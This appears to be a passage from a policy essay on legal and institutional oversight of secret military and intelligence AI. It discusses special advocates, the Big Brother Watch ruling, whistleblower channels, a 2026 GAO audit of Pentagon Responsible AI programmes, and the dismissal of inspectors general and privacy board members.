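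Closed hearings with special advocates give the affected person more help. A special advocate is a security-cleared lawyer who sees the secret evidence and argues for a person who isn't allowed to see it. Britain introduced them in 1997 for immigration cases involving national security, and a 2013 law allowed closed hearings in civil claims generally. Canada also uses them in immigration cases. The advocate can talk freely with the client before seeing the secret material, but normally needs the court's permission to do so afterwards. If the nurse's advocate learns that the case depends on a bus route, the advocate may be forbidden to ask her which bus she takes to work.

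The European Court of Human Rights dealt with part of this problem in *A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009), a case about detaining suspected terrorists. It held that detainees must know enough about the allegations to give their lawyers useful instructions. A summary of an AI lead such as "your movements match those of a courier" would be of little use. The nurse would need to know roughly which movements and when. Her advocate would also need an expert to explain the model's errors. But British special advocates complained in 2011 that they had no practical way to call their own evidence. A court could fix this fairly cheaply by keeping a list of cleared technical experts who do not work for the agencies.

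None of these routes would help the families in Minab. The main American law on compensating foreigners for harm done by US forces excludes combat, and surveillance tribunals do not review missile strikes. Published findings from a military inquiry may be the closest such families get to an answer, which is another reason the delay matters.

### What *Big Brother Watch* requires

The fullest European standard for bulk interception of communications comes from *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*, which the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights decided in May 2021. Campaigners and journalists brought the case after Edward Snowden's leaks. The court accepted that states may use bulk interception, but required "end-to-end safeguards", meaning that the state must assess whether interception is necessary and proportionate at each stage, from collecting the messages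 to analysts reading and sharing them.

The court found three main faults in Britain's old system, which Parliament had by then replaced. A minister had authorised bulk interception without independent approval. The warrant applications had not described the categories of selectors, which are the search terms used to pick out messages. Analysts had been able to use selectors linked to a particular person, such as an email address, without prior internal authorisation. The court also found too little protection for journalists' confidential material.

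A selector is a search term, such as an email address, that a judge can read. The agency enters it, and the system returns the messages that contain it. A model trained to find "courier-like behaviour" may have no list of selectors, only millions of numerical weights, and it can single out the nurse without anyone entering her name. An agency could then say that it used no selector linked to her and so needed no special authorisation, which would follow the wording of the judgment but defeat its purpose. Treating each person whom the model flags as a new selector would prevent this. Analysts would then have to record a reason before reading that person's messages. A senior official could handle approvals for 200 flags a month, but at 200,000 approval would become a formality, and the agency would do better to make the model flag fewer people.

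The court also required a remedy for anyone who suspects interception, whether or not the state has told them about it. The body that provides it must be independent of the executive, though it need not be a court. It must give reasoned and binding decisions, and be able to stop unlawful interception and have the material destroyed. The judges thought well of the Investigatory Powers Tribunal on this point. The judgment did not address what happens when the material has been used to train an AI model. Deleting the nurse's messages does not remove what the model learned from them, and an agency may have to retrain the model to undo it.

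### Reporting from inside

Employees are often the only people who know both that a system is failing and that the agency has said otherwise. A protected channel lets them tell someone authorised to hear it without losing their job or clearance. A leak to the press has no such protection, however serious the wrongdoing. Daniel Hale, a former US Air Force intelligence analyst, was sentenced to 45 months in prison in 2021 for giving a reporter secret documents about drone strikes. The sources who told CNN about the ship may be taking a similar risk, depending on what they revealed.

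The main American channel dates from 1998. An intelligence employee or contractor takes an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible. The agency's head then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. If the inspector general rejects the complaint, the employee can still approach the committees after giving notice and following security instructions. Later laws and a 2012 presidential directive prohibit retaliation, including through the employee's or contractor's security clearance.

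The definition of an urgent concern covers serious problems in intelligence activities, breaches of law in those activities, and false statements to Congress, but not "differences of opinions concerning public policy matters". An engineer who finds that a model misses most trucks under netting has a clear case if a commander has told Congress it works. An engineer who thinks the confidence threshold is too low may be told this is a difference of opinion. A rule could settle such cases by listing AI failures that always count as urgent concerns, such as an undisclosed test failure or a deleted log.

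Other countries have different rules. Britain excludes staff of MI5, MI6 and GCHQ from its general whistleblower protections, though they may lawfully take information to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner if it is relevant to his work. Canadian law allows a public-interest defence for some disclosures of secrets about crimes, but normally only if the person first told the head of their department and then the review body, and neither responded within a reasonable time. This gives officials a reason to respond, because failing to do so may help to excuse a later public disclosure.

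### Evidence on retaliation

Statistics on retaliation are poor, partly because the cases are secret. The Daily Beast reported in 2018 on an unpublished review of 190 retaliation complaints at six American intelligence agencies. The agencies found for the whistleblower in one case, which took 742 days. Some of the other complaints were presumably unfounded, so the figure does not show how often retaliation happens. But someone deciding whether to speak up could reasonably conclude that a complaint about retaliation would probably fail.

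In 2019 the intelligence community's inspector general, Michael Atkinson, judged a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine to be urgent and credible. The acting director of national intelligence withheld it from Congress for weeks on Justice Department advice. Congress eventually received the complaint, but Trump dismissed Atkinson in April 2020. In January 2025 he dismissed about 17 more inspectors general, including the Pentagon's.

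Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth began to overhaul the Pentagon inspector general's office, and said there would be no more anonymous complaints. Supporters of the change think the existing system lets malicious complaints ruin careers. House Oversight Democrats (2025) quoted experts who called the overhaul "a coordinated assault on oversight, accountability, and whistleblowers". An inspector general can reject a weak anonymous complaint after checking it. A complaint about an AI system is often easier to check than one about a person's conduct, because investigators can compare it with the system's logs.

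People can also suffer for reporting bad news through ordinary channels. In 2025, DIA's assessment that US strikes had not destroyed Iran's nuclear facilities contradicted the president and leaked to the press. The agency's director, General Jeffrey Kruse, later lost his job. One of Cohen's sources thought that leaders avoided the standard review of the school strike because they feared a repeat of that episode. This is one person's interpretation of their motives, but analysts will have noticed what happened to Kruse.

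Contractors are more exposed because a company can move an engineer to another project without giving a reason, and the engineer may lose access to secrets along with the post. The dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers showed that private AI companies face the same difficulty. An agency's contracts could let supplier staff report failures directly to a named inspector, and require the company to explain to that inspector why it removed anyone from the project within a year of their report.

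## Judging whether the oversight works

Requiring engineers by contract to report a failing model to a named inspector does little good if the inspector's post is empty or the president can dismiss the inspector for acting on the report. The law sets out an overseer's powers, but a legislator or auditor judging whether the oversight works has to ask how the overseer used them over the past year.

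### Five things to check

| What to check | Evidence to ask for | How the answer can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Complete access | Every request the overseer made, when the agency answered, and the reason for any refusal | An overseer who expects refusals may stop asking |
| Technical staff in post | Filled posts, each person's clearances, and the last model each one tested | The agency may count authorised posts that nobody fills |
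| Findings acted on | What changed in the system, or in how staff use it, after each finding | The agency agrees with a finding, or publishes a document, and changes nothing else |
| Time from model change to re-check | The date of each model change and of the next independent test | An average may leave out tests that never happened |
| Protection from dismissal or loss of funds | Who can dismiss the overseer and how, who sets the budget, and how long posts have been vacant | The law may protect the office but not the person who runs it |

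The Federation of American Scientists' *DoD: Intelligence Secrecy Must Yield to Internal Oversight* (2017) describes a Pentagon directive that gives the department's senior intelligence oversight official "complete and unrestricted access" to information on its intelligence activities, including special access programmes. Intelligence agency heads must also let overseers speak to any employee. But the federation could not tell from outside how well this worked in practice. A legislator could learn more by picking one system from an agency's AI inventory, asking the overseer to get its test record, and noting how long the answer takes.

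Technical staff are hard to find across the government. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) reports that some officials said they had difficulty getting data scientists and other specialists to evaluate contractors' proposals. Overseers need the same kinds of specialists, who must also have security clearances.

An agency's reply to a finding can sound better than it is. The Pentagon's inspector general calls a recommendation "resolved" once managers have agreed to act or proposed a suitable fix, and "closed" only after verifying that they did it, so a resolved recommendation can still be open. Even after a recommendation is closed, the fix may not last. GAO was satisfied when the Pentagon set up a yearly review of whether its 2023 AI strategy needed updating. The "AI-first" strategy followed in January 2026, so an auditor would now have to check whether the reviews still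 happen.

The average time taken to re-check a model is misleading if it leaves out models still waiting to be checked. Suppose an intelligence service changes its models five times in a year. Independent testers check three of the new versions after 10, 20 and 30 days. They have not yet checked the other two, which have been in use for 150 and 200 days. The service can truthfully report that completed checks took 20 days on average. But across all five versions, analysts have relied on an unchecked model for an average of 82 days, and that figure is still rising. The overseer should report the 82-day average and the longest wait, which is 200 days so far.

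Adding the five results into one score would be a mistake, because a serious failure on one can make the others nearly useless. For example, an overseer with perfect access but no engineers may understand little of what it reads. GAO also has a framework for AI accountability that runs from a system's design to its continuous monitoring, but it is meant for the agencies that use AI, not for the bodies that oversee them.

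### The GAO audit of October 2026

The most detailed public evidence on American military AI comes from the audit that GAO published on 14 October 2026, after two years of work. A Senate committee requested the audit, which examined "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's name for its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. Since May 2021 this approach has had six "tenets", which cover matters such as governance, the trust of the troops who use AI, and whether a system's requirements (written statements of what it must do) address its risks.

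GAO surveyed ten parts of the department about one use of AI each. According to *Pentagon Responsible AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), they were the Pentagon's five armed services, two combatant commands (Cyber Command and Special Operations Command) and three agencies: the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which counters weapons of mass destruction, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery. The uses included automatic target recognition and AI agents. Eisner also mentions counter-camouflage, which is similar to the problem of the truck under netting.

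The survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025. The table gives the main answers, as reported in EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

| Answer about the selected use | Respondents, out of ten |
|---|---|
| Had taken at least one step on governance | 10 |
| Had set up an oversight body in guidance, or begun to | 9 |
| Had taken steps to set up oversight activities | 7 |
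| Had identified operational risks | 6 |
| Had not identified operational risks | 4 |
| Had no requirements that matched the Responsible AI tenets | 4 |
| Expected continuous monitoring of the system's output after deployment | 7 |
| Did not know whether there would be continuous monitoring | 3 |

The components had made more progress in creating oversight bodies than in giving them work to do. The four uses without matching requirements are probably the most serious result, because contractors build to the requirements and testers test against them. A system without matching requirements might still be accurate and well supervised, but if it isn't, an inspector has no written standard in its requirements to hold it to. The three who did not know about monitoring may just have been the wrong people to ask, but GAO had asked each of them about a single system.

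The Marine Corps wrote that the department's Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment, so staff who work on the most secret systems may have to do without them. The Air Force wrote that suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or other characteristics. An inspector with complete access to Air Force files could therefore still lack the information needed to judge a model, because the Air Force does not have it either.

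GAO also looked at two bodies that are supposed to help the components: the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which leads on AI across the department, and the Responsible AI Working Council, which has brought the components together since 2021. CDAO officials acknowledged that the council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and said they had been busy with other work, including a toolkit for generative AI. Officials at four components told GAO that working together would have helped with problems they had during the gap. The Air Force, for example, was building its own governance structure and struggled to find out how others had done it. The council has since resumed meeting, but it has no charter setting out its duties or how often it must meet, and GAO warned that the meetings could stop again.

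The CDAO's Responsible AI Division had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). A 2023 memo had authorised the ten posts, including one for an AI ethicist. Officials thought the division was unlikely to fill the vacancies while the CDAO was restructuring. The division is meant to build trust in AI through rigorous testing and monitoring, but also to speed up adoption and remove regulatory barriers. These two jobs can conflict, and a staff of three will probably do one of them less well.

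The Pentagon's 2022 plan for Responsible AI contained 64 tasks. In April 2026, nearly four years later, the CDAO's own records showed 29 of them (45%) unfinished. That count weights all tasks equally, even though naming or hiring a Responsible AI lead, one of the first tasks the components completed, is much easier than building a reliable test.

GAO recommended that the CDAO give the council a charter and address the division's staffing needs. The Pentagon agreed to both by email. GAO lists both as open and has set no completion date. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out earlier recommendations on AI staffing and collaboration, which were still open in May 2026. One of these was to set a timeline for defining and identifying the department's AI workforce. The Pentagon partly agreed, produced a plan in August 2024 and said it needed more money, but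 GAO had heard nothing further by September 2025. The Pentagon's agreement to the new recommendations may therefore not mean much until it acts on them.

### What ten uses cannot show

As GAO cautioned, the survey cannot show how common these problems are. It covered ten uses, less than 3% of the 378 the Pentagon reported, and officials thought that count was probably too low. GAO did not pick the ten at random. Even if it had, four out of ten would be consistent with a true share from about 12% to 74%. If the components had a say in which uses GAO examined, they may have offered the ones they were proudest of, and the rest could be worse.

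The survey also relied on what officials said about their own systems. If officials say a component will monitor a model continuously, that does not show that anyone reads the results. The audit gives no error rates for the ten systems, which did not include any from some important users of AI, such as the National Security Agency and the CIA.

The survey also closed fourteen months before the audit came out, although GAO updated its case summaries to March 2026. During those months, the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, adopted its "AI-first" strategy and used Maven in a war. An audit this slow mostly describes out-of-date systems when the software changes every few months.

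The audit's findings on the council, the vacancies and the unfinished tasks are firmer than its survey results, because they cover the whole department rather than a sample. The survey still shows that such gaps exist. A committee could send the same survey questions to the owners of all 378 uses and have an auditor check a random sample of the answers against test records.

### The Pentagon's AI office before and after its demotion

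The DoD Inspector General had already found weaknesses like those GAO found, in an evaluation of the CDAO published on 14 November 2024. The evaluators had planned to examine how the CDAO made AI policy and how it bought and developed AI. They found basic policy documents so overdue that they limited the evaluation to those, and said they would consider examining purchasing later.

The deputy secretary had wanted a directive defining the CDAO's role by 1 June 2022. Two years after that date, it was still a draft. Officials blamed the amount of coordination it needed and a shortage of staff to publish policy. People in the department were confused about what the CDAO was responsible for. A plan for carrying out the 2023 AI strategy was also late.

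The inspector general recommended finishing both the plan and the directive. The CDAO neither agreed nor disagreed, but it handed over an approved plan, and the inspector general closed that recommendation. The directive took longer, but GAO's 2026 audit cites a published version. However, the office's council had no charter in 2026, just as the office itself had none in 2024.

By then the office had also stopped reporting directly to the deputy secretary of defense. On 14 August 2025, the day GAO's survey closed, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg placed it under the under secretary for research and engineering. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) calls this "an effective demotion". Feinberg wrote that the move would bring research, engineering and operational use closer together and speed up delivery. Jack Shanahan, a retired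 general who ran the CDAO's predecessor, thought it signaled to the force that AI was not a priority.

Shanahan's fear looks mistaken about AI in general, given how quickly the Pentagon has adopted it since. It fits the Responsible AI work better, because officials gave the restructuring as the reason for leaving posts empty. The move also created a conflict of interest, because the staff who write guidance on responsible use now work under Emil Michael, the under secretary who pressed Anthropic to drop its limits on military use. The Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology, once reported to the same under secretary's office, and senior officials reportedly said this "impeded its influence". Congress reversed that arrangement in a law for fiscal year 2024, which made the unit's director report directly to the secretary.

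### Removing the watchdogs and keeping the law

None of these changes amended a statute, and American watchdogs have also lost much of their independence without a change in the law. On 24 January 2025 the White House dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general in a two-sentence email that cited "changing priorities", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*. Their agencies then cut off their access to buildings, devices and networks. Those dismissed included Robert Storch, the Pentagon's inspector general. His office had published its evaluation of the CDAO ten weeks earlier, but nothing suggests that this was the reason for his dismissal.

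The law lets a president dismiss an inspector general, but he must give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons specific to the case. President Trump gave neither. Senators asked him for both, and CBS News reported that he had not responded by the time a judge ruled.

Storch and seven others sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes found it "obvious" that Trump had broken the law, according to Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can't be reinstated despite Trump's 'obvious' law breaking, court decides* (2025). But she refused to reinstate them, because the president could give proper notice and dismiss them again after 30 days. Her reasoning makes sense for the people involved but leaves the notice rule with little force. An inspector who is dismissed immediately loses 30 days in which they could have finished an urgent report, secured evidence and warned Congress.

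The inspectors general's offices still exist, and the Senate has confirmed new inspectors general, including one for the CIA. Democrats criticised the new one at the Department of Veterans Affairs because she had been a senior adviser to the secretary she would oversee. The president has also replaced the acting heads of three inspectors general's offices. The one at the Education Department had told Congress that officials were stonewalling an investigation. These replacements were lawful, since the new acting heads came from inspectors general's offices. But anyone who takes such a job now knows they may be replaced after complaining to Congress.

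The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board lost its quorum in the same week. Its Democratic members received emails telling them to resign within two days or be dismissed. Only Beth Williams, a Republican, remained, as noted in Just Security's *"Fired" Member of U.S. Privacy Oversight Board Discusses What He Considers at Stake*. Two of the Democrats, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued, alleging that the dismissals were meant to stop Congress and the public from learning how the administration treats privacy, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*.

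Judge Reggie Walton ruled for the fired board members in May 2025. The board's statute does not expressly protect its members from removal, but he found that the board's independent design implied this protection. Otherwise the members would be "beholden to the very authority" they were supposed to oversee, as quoted in The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*. On 1 July the D.C. Circuit (2025) suspended his order. The appeals judges thought the government would probably win, because the president can normally remove officials of this rank at will unless Congress clearly provides otherwise. The court later put the case on hold until the Supreme Court had decided a similar one.

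The delay has already made part of the dispute moot. Felten's term had expired, and the law let him stay on only until 29 January 2026, so no ruling can reinstate him. LeBlanc's term runs until January 2028.

### The president's argument and its critics

The Justice Department argued that Congress gave the privacy board's members no clear protection from removal when it rewrote the board's statute in 2007, according to MLex's *US DOJ tells appeals court Congress did not grant PCLOB members removal protections* (2025). The White House also claimed more broadly that the Constitution lets a president remove "personnel who exercise his executive authority", as quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025). The White House had called the dismissed inspectors general "rogue, partisan bureaucrats", and its lawyers argued that even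 the limits on dismissing them intrude on the president's powers.

On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court largely accepted the broader claim for agencies that regulate, ruling 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress could not stop a president from dismissing members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Court reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, so anyone else who uses it does so on the president's behalf, and the president must be able to remove them. On this view, removal makes officials accountable to the president, who is accountable to the voters. The three dissenters replied that the Constitution does not mention removal and that Congress has created independent agencies since 1887.

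The decision's effect on watchdogs is less clear. The court did not fully define executive power, but its examples were making binding rules, judging cases and suing companies in the government's name. The privacy board only reviews programmes, gives advice and publishes reports. Chief Justice John Roberts accepted that "not all offices created by Congress necessarily come with executive power" (Michigan Public, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026), though his examples were federal courts and the Federal Reserve. The inspectors general have a different argument, because their statute has always let the president dismiss them if he first explained why.

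The case for presidential control seems much weaker for a body that only reports, because it leaves every decision with the president, whereas an independent regulator can impose rules that no elected official chose. Voters also need independent reports to hold a president responsible for secret programmes. The government's best answer is probably that an inspector general can demand documents and badly damage a programme with a biased report, so somebody elected should be able to stop an inspector who abuses the job. The 30-day rule allows for that if the president says what the abuse was.

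Neither lawsuit appears to have ended by early December 2026. In July, Reyes told both sides to prepare for a ruling without a trial. Because she has refused to reinstate the inspectors general, they would probably receive back pay but not their jobs if they won. Under the appeals judges' reasoning, members of the privacy board have no protection from removal unless Congress writes it into the statute, and the courts may strike down such a provision under *Slaughter*.

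Some of Congress's other options suit regulators better than watchdogs. The Congressional Research Service mentions quorum rules, which stop an agency from acting when it has too few members. These rules may discourage a president from emptying a regulator, because it could then not use its powers. But a president may want a watchdog to be unable to investigate. For secret AI, the penalty for a vacancy should therefore fall on the agency being watched. Congress could, for example, bar new high-risk uses of AI until the overseer can work again.

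Congress could also place the watchdog in the legislative branch. According to Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers*, the majority said Congress may create independent agencies "to assist it with its functions". GAO already works this way. Its head serves a 15-year term, and the president alone cannot dismiss them. But GAO's history with the CIA shows that an overseer outside the executive may get much less access. An inspector general tends to have better access but less protection from dismissal.

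Inspection staff have kept more job protection than their bosses, at least for now. In October 2026, Judge Jesse Furman rejected the claim that the president's constitutional powers override the law protecting career federal staff (Wagner, 2026, *Judge: 'Article II' firings violate separation of powers, civil service law*). *Slaughter* left that question open, so higher courts may disagree. If his view holds, an engineer in an inspector general's office would be harder to dismiss than the inspector general.

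### Police powers for the intelligence inspector general

Some Republicans in Congress want to strengthen one of these offices, the intelligence community's inspector general. In July 2026 the House intelligence committee approved a bill that would give it the same law enforcement powers as inspectors general in cabinet departments, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill*. Those powers generally include making arrests and carrying out search warrants. The committee's chairman, Rick Crawford, has pushed for the change with Senator Chuck Grassley.

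The inspector general, Christopher Fox, supports it. He told a closed meeting in June that the lack of these powers had inhibited oversight. He thought an inspector who had them during earlier intelligence scandals could have found misconduct sooner, preserved evidence, protected whistleblowers and forced the agencies to answer before public hearings became the only remedy. He also thought the powers would have "changed the incentives" of officials. His argument is plausible, but he was asking for more authority for his own office, and nobody can test a claim about what would have happened decades ago.

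Federal News Network reported no objections, though the committee debated most of the bill in private. The powers may not fit the problem. A search warrant could help if a contractor were deleting the logs of a failed model, but not if nobody had tested the model, because failing to test is usually not a crime. To deal with an untested model, the office would need engineers and a right to run the system.

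The same bill criticises the intelligence agencies for leaving a "significant" amount of funding out of the budget documents they send to Congress. Only one of them has ever passed a financial audit without reservations, although the law has required yearly audited accounts since 2014. Better accounts might help oversight of AI more than arrests would, because an inspector who can trace spending can find systems missing from the inventory.

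The larger risk is that the president can still dismiss the inspector general and choose the next one. A compliant inspector could use the new powers to hunt for whoever told CNN about the Chinese ship, instead of using them against officials who hide a failure.
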